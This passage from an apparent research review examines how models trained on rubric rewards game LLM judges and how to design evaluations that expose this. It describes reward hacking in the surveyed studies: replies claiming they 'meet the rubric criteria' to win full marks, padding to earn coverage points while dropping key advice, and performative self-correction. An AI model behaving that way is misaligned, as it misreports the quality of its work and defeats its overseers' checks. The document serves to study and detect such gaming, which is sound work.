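Mahmoud and colleagues traced such a divergence to individual criteria. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it was between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When the model being trained had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the share on medical questions again started near 39% and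 rose by about 25 points.

The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0%, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the reply met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied or left out. In 29.4%, it accepted the right topic in place of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but they were split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions. A better judge therefore makes fewer of these errors but still makes all three kinds.

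A judge can also reward a reply for saying that it is good. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric-based training on science questions. In one, the model first learned to copy answers written by a stronger model that could see the rubric. After 600 steps of rubric-based training, a keyword search found that 75.2% of replies contained statements about their own correctness, structure or compliance. When asked to derive a physical distribution, the model said that the derivation was complete and that the response "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave the reply full marks even though it did not include the derivation.

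The researchers then had the same judge rescore the flagged replies and told it not to credit such claims. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In the other preparation, the model wrote its own replies and learned from the stronger model's probabilities for each next word. After the same rubric-based training, the search flagged only 1.7% of its replies, and its score fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. The stronger model had been told to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric, so the model that copied its answers may have picked up the habit from them. The problem also varies in severity. In the paper's main comparison, where a different judge had to quote evidence for its decisions, models prepared by copying scored 0.682 and 0.815 on science.

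The line "I have reviewed this answer and it is free of flattery" is the same kind of claim. A model rewarded for such statements may produce them readily when a scaffold prompts it to check for flattery.

### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect judge can apply only the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one they had trained on medical questions using the better judge. The three panel models chose the trained model's reply on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

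This may be because of how the criteria were weighted. Criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the reply to be true or to leave something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. However, the analysis is correlational, with one training run per set-up, and judges without a rubric are also an imperfect standard.

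*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored its replies to HealthBench conversations in two ways. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on more general criteria that practising physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, and that were never used in training. After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and replies became about four times as long. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

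Training harmed only some kinds of tasks. The table shows how often two judges preferred the untrained model when they had no rubric, and how appropriateness changed in a separate comparison of 200 questions per domain.

| Domain | Untrained preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
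| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and appropriateness rose too, so rubric-based training can bring a broad improvement. On dialogue, both leaned towards the trained model, one only slightly. On science, the two judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same models, which shows how unreliable a single judge without a rubric can be.

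The researchers could predict part of the medical result before training anything. They edited the untrained model's replies to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. That deletion had about as much effect as a paraphrase with the same meaning, which moved the reward by about 1 point. A model could therefore increase its reward by dropping the recommendation and naming one more condition.

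*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss in appropriateness to summing points across criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Having the judge give one score for the whole list, with the wording unchanged, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.7. Grouping the same criteria so that a reply had to meet every criterion in a group to earn any of its points raised it to 34.9. These results are good evidence that the method of combining criteria matters. But each change recovered less than 40% of the 28-point loss, so the omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise could still account for much of the rest.

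Reply length may matter more than the researchers think. In one control, they halved the length limit, which made replies 42% shorter than the trained model's but raised appropriateness only to 27.1. They concluded that length isn't the cause. But the shorter replies were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control doesn't show what would happen if replies were as short as they were before training.

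### Showing the model its rubric

A model can't learn from good replies that it never writes. RuscaRL, the method that Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, introduced, tries to solve this by using the rubric as a temporary scaffold. When the model writes eight replies to a question, the prompt for the first contains all the criteria, the prompt for the last contains none, and the others fall in between. The share shown at step t is

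share = (8 − i) / 7 × 1 / (1 + e^(125(t − 0.2)))

where i is the reply's number and t runs from 0 to 1 over the course of training. The second factor stays close to 1 until about 15% of the way through and is almost zero by 25%, so the model spends most of its training without the scaffold. The training update also treats every reply as an answer to the bare question, so that the model learns to write such replies unprompted.

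The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HealthBench and LLMEval-Med test medical answers more broadly, while MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams with an answer key.

| Training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 | 56.3 |
| Rubric as reward only | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 | 56.3 |
| Rubric also shown, then withdrawn | 56.4 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 56.5 |
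| Rubric also shown throughout | 36.8 | 56.1 | 57.9 | 52.4 |

RuscaRL gained 33.0 points on HealthBench but only 1.7 and 0.2 on the two exams. The HealthBench gain could still be real, because practice at giving advice could improve a model's advice without teaching it new medical facts. The exam scores do rule out a large general gain in medical knowledge. Most of the HealthBench gain came from using the rubric as a reward; the scaffold added 4.4 points. When the rubric stayed in the prompt throughout training, the model did much worse, probably because it came to depend on the rubric.

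Results varied more for models that had not been trained to follow instructions. One version of Llama gained 12.8 points on MedQA with RuscaRL, though some of that gain may reflect learning to answer in the required form. For a similar version of Qwen2.5-7B, training that used the rubric only as a reward raised the HealthBench score by 33.5 points but lowered the MedQA score by 7.1, a loss that the rubric score alone would not have shown.

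*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* retested RuscaRL on Qwen3-4B. Coverage rose about as much as with ordinary rubric-based training, and appropriateness fell just as much. The scaffold helped the model find high-scoring replies, but the score was still the sum of the same criteria.

### When rubrics track correct answers

Rubrics have a better record in mathematics, where researchers can use an answer key to check which criteria go with correct solutions. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model writes criteria for its own reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. The method keeps a criterion only if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer across several attempts at the same problem.

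Adding this reward to the usual one for correct answers raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.7 points on three sets of competition problems. The model also improved when rewarded on the criteria alone, but not when rewarded at random. Putting the criteria in the prompt as hints also improved its answers to competition problems. Because this scaffold gain was measured with an outcome check, a judge's bias toward certain wording can't explain it. But the researchers report no test with placebo hints, and because the model writes its criteria after seeing an attempt at the problem, the hints may contain useful information from that attempt.

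Meeting the criteria correlated more strongly with correctness as training went on. This is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the method, which selected criteria that had this correlation and rewarded the model for writing them. Even the version that gave no reward for correct answers used the answer key to choose the criteria, and an evaluator of advice has no such key.

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, assigned each rubric criterion to the step of a solution it concerned and kept the reward for correct answers separate. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 72.5% accuracy on six mathematics tests, compared with 69.0% when a single rubric score applied to the whole solution and 67.3% for the best method without rubrics. With the whole-solution score, the average number of self-correction phrases per reply rose from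 0.9 to 25.4, possibly as a side effect.

The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, since the rubric rewards visible checking. However, they did not compare against a model trained on correct answers alone, and such training might also increase self-correction. They also say the rubric reward caused the repetition, but by their definition the untrained model got stuck in loops more often (56.8% of replies) than the model trained with the whole-solution score (48.1%).

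### Learning what is being graded

A stronger hypothesis is that training on rubrics teaches models to infer what a grader will reward and supply it. In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne described demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that tell participants what the experimenter expects. Participants who notice these cues may behave as expected only during the experiment. Models may respond to similar cues, and the stakeholder prompt provides them by naming the three things that the rubric counts.

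Mahmoud and colleagues measured something close to this. They had the model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how probable it would have found the same replies without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

A gap near zero means that the model writes much the same replies whether or not it can see the rubric. The gap shrank early in training, and its course over training had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the score from the panel of stronger judges. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap stopped shrinking midway, although that judge's scores kept rising. The model had apparently learned to anticipate what such rubrics reward, and its later gains probably came from exploiting the judge's errors.

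Anticipating a rubric isn't necessarily a fault, since a good doctor who has never seen the rubric would also meet many of its criteria. A model can also discover a hidden bonus, as in the self-praise experiment, without any idea of a grader, because reinforcement strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. A simple habit should appear regardless of what the prompt suggests about grading, while a model that infers what the grader rewards should change its replies when those cues change. None of these training studies tested for that difference. Ahmed and colleagues varied how much a prompt looked like a test, but their prompts also gave different instructions.

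*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) shows why the difference matters, using alignment training experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

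The failure on the audits could mean that the model learned a narrow habit, or that it learned to respond to how the test looks. The success of the advice training is harder to dismiss as teaching to the test, because giving advice differs from facing the dilemma oneself. A high score is therefore weaker evidence when the test resembles the training, even if the model behaves in the test exactly as the developer wanted.

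The stakeholder prompt may affect models differently depending on their earlier training. A model trained with rubric-based rewards may respond to "check for flattery" with the kind of text that earned points in training. The prompt could then raise its score more than that of a model without this training, even if the prompt doesn't improve its advice. A developer could test this prediction by comparing versions of one model from before and after rubric-based training.

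### Rubric dropout and held-out criteria

Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by leaving out a random share of the criteria at every training step. All replies to a question face the same reduced list, so their scores remain comparable. If a criterion contributes a points to a reply's lead over the group average, and each criterion has a probability f of being left out, then

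average lead = (1 − f) × sum of a

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of a²

Suppose one reply leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f at 0.5, both leads average 2, but the variance is 4 for the first reply and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion less dependable than the reward for a broad improvement.

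The table gives Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B on the separate tests, with one training run per condition.

| Criteria left out | Medical: best | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: best | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping some of the rubric criteria during training hardly changed the best scores but reduced the later decline. On science, the model still lost 16.4 points after its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with none dropped. But on the medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than ordinary training, as did a method that gave more weight to the criteria on which replies differed most. Dropping similar criteria together worked somewhat better than dropping them independently.

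Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary science run reached 67.5% near step 200, about 10 points above the late average of the best dropout run. To know when to stop, developers need a signal other than the training judge, such as a stronger judge or the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues calculated. In all four of their runs, that gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The formulas also show that dropout leaves the target unchanged on average, so it can't make up for a rubric that has no criterion for whether the advice is true.

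Held-out criteria can reveal such an omission if they differ in kind from the training criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, HealthBench's conversations were new to the model, but only the physicians' criteria revealed the loss.

Those criteria are also informative only while they are kept out of training. If a developer trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the highest appropriateness score, the selection itself favours versions that happen to suit the physicians' criteria or the judge applying them.

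## Designing an evaluation that can tell the two apart

If a developer keeps rewriting the stakeholder prompt until its score rises, this selection can also spoil the test of the scaffold. A fair test therefore uses new cases that the evaluator collects after the prompt is final.

The evaluation also needs a different table from Campbell and Fiske's. Their matrix correlates scores across subjects, whereas a claim about a scaffold is about how the average score changes between two conditions. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014) point out in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* that a correlation between parents' and teachers' ratings shows whether both rank the children in the same order, but not whether both give the same ratings on average. If the stakeholder prompt made a judge add ten points to every reply, the correlations among the scaffolded replies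 would not change.

A judge that agrees with people about individual outputs can't necessarily predict the effect of a change. Schultzberg (2026) draws this distinction in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* and argues that the usual validation covers only agreement.

### The gain matrix

A gain matrix has constructs as rows and methods as columns. Each cell contains

gain = average score with the scaffold − average score with the placebo

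For the stakeholder prompt, the rows are resistance to flattery, honest uncertainty and arithmetic. The prompt should improve the first two and leave arithmetic unchanged. The columns are a rubric judge, an outcome check and blinded human raters.

Each case describes a decision that involves a calculation. It comes in two versions, one from a user hoping for a yes and one from a user hoping for a no. A third of the plans are sound and a third are unsound. In the rest, the user leaves out a decisive fact, such as when a restaurant's lease ends. After every reply, the same follow-up message asks the model to choose "go ahead", "don't" or "can't say yet", so the parser has the same task in every condition.

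| Construct | Judge and human raters ask | Outcome check |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattery | Is the advice independent of what the user hopes to hear? | The verdict is the same for both users |
| Honest uncertainty | Does the reply recognise what it can't know? | The model chooses "can't say yet" when the fact is missing, and only then |
| Arithmetic | Is the sum right? | The figure matches the answer key |

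A case passes only if both of its replies pass. A model that always answered "don't" would pass the flattery check, so the evaluator also reports how often the verdict is right.

The placebo prompt has the same length, tone and verdict line as the stakeholder prompt, but its headings are "Summary", "Timeline" and "Clarity check". Subtracting the placebo's score from the stakeholder prompt's score removes the effects of their shared length and format. It also removes any real benefit of working in ordered steps, so the evaluator should also run the model without either prompt and report the placebo's gain over that baseline. Testing the stakeholder headings without the instructions beneath them shows whether those instructions matter.

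A badly chosen placebo can invalidate the comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and compared prompts that pressed them to answer. One prompt told the model to assume the thing existed, which made an invented answer legitimate. Crayton set aside a comparison that used this prompt as its baseline, because no rescoring could make it measure pressure. A placebo that told the model to be encouraging would have the same fault, since it would invite flattery.

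The judge scores the replies as the model wrote them, since that is the score a developer would normally report. For the human raters, a program first removes the headings and any statement about having checked for flattery. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cleaned replies in a similar way before its judge scored them. Evidence from medicine supports this precaution. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefit by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective scales, though an analysis that mixed objective and subjective outcomes found no such bias. The raters should also guess which condition produced each reply, because accuracy well above chance would show that the cleaning had failed.

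Having the judge score the cleaned replies as well costs little. If its gain shrinks, the headings and stock phrases produced the difference.

The judge's column may include what education researchers call treatment-inherent measures, which test content that only the experimental group studied. Slavin and Madden (2009), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments*, compared these with tests of content that both groups had covered equally, and the treatment-inherent measures showed much larger effects in every comparison. A rubric that gives a point for checking for flattery is treatment-inherent, because only the scaffolded model has been told to check. Slavin and Madden recommend excluding such measures or at least reporting them separately, as a separate column for the judge's scores does.

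### Three invented results

The numbers in the next three tables are invented. Each cell shows the percentage of cases that pass with the scaffold minus the percentage that pass with the placebo.

In the first result, the gain is real:

| Construct | Rubric judge | Outcome check | Blinded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattery | 72 − 60 = +12 | 66 − 56 = +10 | 69 − 58 = +11 |
| Honest uncertainty | 64 − 55 = +9 | 58 − 50 = +8 | 61 − 53 = +8 |
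| Arithmetic | 81 − 80 = +1 | 78 − 78 = 0 | 79 − 79 = 0 |

The three methods agree within two points in every row, and arithmetic scores hardly change. The evaluator can conclude that the stakeholder prompt improves both targets on cases like these more than a generic prompt with the same structure does, but can't tell from the table which instruction helped.

In the second result, the judge produces the gain:

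| Construct | Rubric judge | Outcome check | Blinded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattery | 72 − 60 = +12 | 57 − 56 = +1 | 59 − 58 = +1 |
| Honest uncertainty | 66 − 55 = +11 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 54 − 53 = +1 |
| Arithmetic | 90 − 80 = +10 | 78 − 78 = 0 | 79 − 79 = 0 |

A developer who had only the judge's flattery score would report the same 12 points as before. But on arithmetic, the judge marks 10 points more sums correct with the scaffold, while scoring against the answer key shows no gain. The judge is evidently rewarding something common to all the scaffolded replies, such as a careful tone, so its scores can't show whether the prompt reduces flattery.

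The third result is mixed:

| Construct | Rubric judge | Outcome check | Blinded humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to flattery | 74 − 60 = +14 | 62 − 56 = +6 | 65 − 58 = +7 |
| Honest uncertainty | 67 − 55 = +12 | 50 − 50 = 0 | 54 − 53 = +1 |
| Arithmetic | 88 − 80 = +8 | 78 − 78 = 0 | 79 − 79 = 0 |

Here the prompt seems to reduce flattery by about 6 or 7 points, roughly half of what the judge reports. Correcting the judge by subtracting the 8-point gain it reports on arithmetic is unreliable. The result for flattery is 14 − 8 = 6, which matches the outcome check, but the result for uncertainty is 12 − 8 = 4, where the other methods find almost nothing. The subtraction assumes that the judge's bias is equal in every row, the same assumption that weakens a marker variable, but this judge probably gives extra credit for phrases about uncertainty. The evaluator can claim a moderate improvement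 in resistance to flattery and should make no claim about uncertainty.

### When the other methods miss a real gain

If only the judge's scores improve, the judge may also be detecting something the other methods miss. The outcome check records only the verdict, so it can't register better reasons for the same advice, and human raters may skim past them. A method also has no room to show an improvement when nearly every case already passes. For example, İşcan's strong coding model started so close to the maximum score that its four conditions were statistically equivalent within 5 points, which is little evidence that the scaffold can't help.

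The arithmetic row in the second table makes this explanation implausible, since a judge is unlikely to identify correct sums that an answer key misses. Without that row, a 12-point gain in the judge's flattery scores alongside 1-point gains in two other columns would be ambiguous.

The evaluator can check each method's sensitivity by planting improvements. From the placebo replies, the evaluator chooses failed cases that make up 20% of the total and has people rewrite the advice so that those cases should pass. The evaluator then asks the model the follow-up question with the rewritten reply in place of the model's own. Every column should rise by 20 points. The outcome check's zero in the matrix is informative if the check rises by 17 points in this test, but not if it rises by only 2.

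The planted cases also help put the columns on a common scale. Schultzberg shows that if a judge makes errors at the same rates in both conditions, then

measured gain = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gain

where sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes and specificity the share of bad ones that it fails. The same formula applies to human raters. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.80, they would report a true gain of 12 points as 7.2. A judge with 0.95 for both would report 10.8. A modest gap between two columns can therefore arise without any bias towards the scaffold.

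### Testing the gains

Both conditions use the same cases, so the evaluator should compare them case by case. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE = √(variance of the differences / number of cases)

Suppose the judge's 12-point flattery gain comes from 400 cases, of which 76 pass only with the scaffold and 28 only with the placebo. The variance of the per-case differences is 104/400 − 0.12², or about 0.25, so the standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 17 points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent would raise the standard error to 3.3 points.

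To show that the judge sees a larger gain than the outcome check does, the evaluator has to test the gap between their gains. Finding that one gain is significant and the other isn't doesn't establish a gap, since the two could fall just on either side of the threshold. The test is an interaction between condition and method, and it amounts to a difference of differences:

gap for one case = (judge's scaffold score − judge's placebo score) − (outcome check's scaffold score − outcome check's placebo score)

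In the second table, the average gap for flattery is 12 − 1 = 11 points. If each gain has a variance of 0.25 and the two have a correlation of 0.2 across cases, the gap has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.40. The average gap has a standard error of 3.2 points and an interval of about 5 to 17 points, so the judge's excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

The number of cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level is

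n = 7.84 × variance / effect²

With these variances, detecting a 5-point gain in one cell takes about 780 cases, and detecting a 5-point gap between two columns takes about 1,250. With 400 cases, the evaluator could reliably detect only gains of at least about 7 points and gaps of at least about 9. Miller's example needs only 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, but it assumes scores that vary less than pass-or-fail marks.

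Running each case several times helps up to a point. In a hypothetical test of 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But repeated answers to one case are not independent. If their correlation is ρ, m repeats inflate the variance by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ compared with m independent cases. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports factors from 2.4 to 12.4 for 13 repeats of 36 programming tasks. At the upper end, 468 paired results carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. Related questions cause the same problem. Miller found that allowing for groups of questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. For the stakeholder prompt, the evaluator should average all the results for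 a case before calculating the standard error, and treat ten variations on the restaurant as one group.

Claiming that arithmetic didn't change requires an equivalence test, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference. Before seeing the data, the evaluator chooses a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise as large as the margin. In practice, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin.

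With a margin of 3 points, arithmetic passes the equivalence test if 12 of the 400 cases gain a correct sum and 12 lose one, because the change is 0 with an interval of −2 to +2. The outcome check's 1-point flattery gain in the second table fails because its interval, −3.1 to +5.1, extends beyond the margin. The evaluator has shown that the judge overstates the gain, but not that the true gain is negligible. If the true gain were zero, the evaluator would need about 2,400 cases for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

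A statistically significant difference can still be negligible. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, for example, the ReAct scaffold lost 0.8 points, a difference that was significant (p = 0.017) but within the study's 2-point margin.

The equivalence margin needs a practical reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. For advice, the margin could be the smallest improvement that would justify the prompt's extra cost. An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the interval can always make it wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from the data, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be and doesn't declare equivalence.

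Testing nine cells also raises the risk of a false positive. If nothing had changed and the cells were independent, at least one would appear significant at the 0.05 level 37% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and requiring the smallest of the nine to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing evaluations, applies this correction to every comparison, not just the interesting ones.

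This protection can cause the evaluator to miss a real finding. In the third table, the outcome check's 6-point gain has a p-value of about 0.016 if its standard error is 2.5. With similar errors in the other cells, it would rank fifth among the p-values and would have to be below 0.01. The evaluator can avoid this problem by naming a single claim in advance, for example that flattery improves in both the outcome check and the human ratings. Because both tests must succeed, each can use the ordinary 5% level. The evaluator can then use the other cells for diagnosis.

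### Reliability figures that mislead

The overall accuracy or consistency figure that developers often cite for a judge doesn't show whether it makes the same errors in both conditions. Crayton's automatic scorer had a pooled F1 of 0.916 on 288 replies, measured against labels from a separate language model. Yet its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though with so few replies per prompt, the overall variation across prompts wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.105). A larger comparison gave firmer evidence. It scored the replies to every prompt for the same 300 model-question pairs, 50 for each of the six models. According to the scorer's labels, a prompt expressing confidence in the model raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one. The rise was only 2.3 points under the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Two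 other comparisons had the same direction under both sets of labels.

The distortion follows from simple accounting. In each condition, the scorer's bias is

bias = false-positive rate × share of bad replies − false-negative rate × share of good replies

and the measured gain is wrong by the difference between the two biases. In an example of Schultzberg's, the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge wrongly passes 5% of bad replies in both conditions, but wrongly fails 10% of good replies in the old condition and 13% in the new one. Its bias is −4.45 points before the change and −6.70 after it, so it reports a true gain of 2 points as a loss of 0.25.

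Internal consistency is a worse guide to a judge's accuracy. One common coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the replies. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge short science answers whose correct scores were known by construction. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct scores. A perfect judge would also have scored about 0.52, so the low figure reflected the set of answers rather than the judge's errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. The error rates were far more useful, showing that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer had left out and rejected 0.1% of those it contained.

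Zhu found a similar problem with two statistics that look like the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision. A perfect scorer received between 0.54 and 0.68 on the dependability index and between 0.75 and 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. Anyone with correct labels for some replies can run the same check by calculating the coefficient on those labels.

Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, depends on how common each label is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), people answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time. Kappa for those answers was 0.411, but Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, was 0.846. A successful scaffold changes how common the labels are, so it can change kappa too. Suppose a judge catches 90% of flattering replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 40% of the placebo replies are flattering, the judge's kappa with the correct labels is 0.85. If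 the scaffold cuts flattery to 5%, kappa falls to 0.61, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. Kappa and AC1 can also move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), changing which documents counted raised kappa for all six pairs of models and lowered AC1 for all six.

The evaluator should report the judge's false passes and false failures separately for each condition, measured against blinded human labels on a random sample of replies. A sample of difficult replies helps find the judge's errors but misstates how common they are. In principle, the evaluator can also use these error rates to correct the judge's scores, with the method in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Comparing corrected scores requires many labels. When Crayton corrected one 11.3-point difference using 48 labelled replies per prompt, the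 estimate fell to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Cost and a smaller version

With 400 cases, two users per case and four conditions, the model writes 3,200 replies. Adding cases to the outcome check costs little, so that check could run on the 2,400 cases needed to establish equivalence. Human raters are the main expense. Having three raters read each scaffold and placebo reply for 400 cases takes 4,800 readings, or 240 hours at three minutes each. At six ratings per person, the average in Contreras's study, the evaluator would need 800 people. Using one rater per reply would save money but give much noisier scores. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a single person's grade had a reliability of 0.571, compared with 0.802 for the panel's average.

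A developer with a small budget could keep the scaffold and the placebo, the flattery and arithmetic rows, and the judge and outcome-check columns, which leaves four cells. The arithmetic row is worth keeping because a program can score it and because evaluators so often leave such a row out. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 50 uses of language models for measurement. Researchers checked agreement with another measure in 38 of them, but checked any other aspect of validity in only a few. Before running anything, the developer can also give the judge the headings without any advice, which takes one call.

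With 200 cases, this version can reliably detect a gain of about 10 points in one cell or a gap of about 12 points between the judge and the outcome check. That is enough to expose a badly misleading judge but not to confirm a modest improvement. Two people could also read 100 random replies without knowing which condition each came from. Crayton estimates that about 20 bad replies per condition are enough to distinguish false-positive rates of 3% and 33%, but that detecting a 10-point difference takes about 292.

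The evaluation can be even simpler if the developer makes a narrower claim. A developer who claims only that the prompt makes verdicts easier for software to read needs strict and lenient scores but no human raters.

### What the design can't settle

People may disagree about what counts as flattery. If a user knows that the restaurant will probably lose money and wants to help his brother anyway, some people would call an encouraging reply flattery, and others would call it respect for his values. The reversed-hopes check avoids part of this dispute, but someone still has to decide which differences between the two users are mere hopes and which are good reasons for different advice. Two careful teams could decide differently and find different gains. They can publish their cases, but more data won't show which team is right.

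Human raters may share the judge's preferences. A measured tone or a list of considerations remains after headings are removed, and people may reward these as readily as a model does. Agreement can't rule this out because, as *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* explains, an error that every rater makes produces the same scores as accurate ratings would if the truth were different. If the judge's and the humans' scores both show a 12-point gain but a sensitive outcome check shows none, the evaluator shouldn't settle the matter by majority vote.

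Wording may itself improve reasoning. The word "flattery" could make a model more careful, which would raise scores on the outcome check. That gain would be real even if the procedure under the heading did nothing. Replacing the word with "telling people what they want to hear" may not remove the effect, because the phrase means much the same thing, and no rewording can remove a word's influence while keeping everything it conveys.

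A clean gain matrix also doesn't show that customers will be better off. Schultzberg argues that a developer can learn whether they will be only from a series of past changes, by comparing each change's effect on the test with its effect on users. In an illustration with 183 headline changes from a news site, a judge's ratings of clarity explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, although both measurements were fairly precise. A weak relationship is unsurprising because clarity and clicks are different things, but a developer who had tested only clarity wouldn't have known how weak it was.
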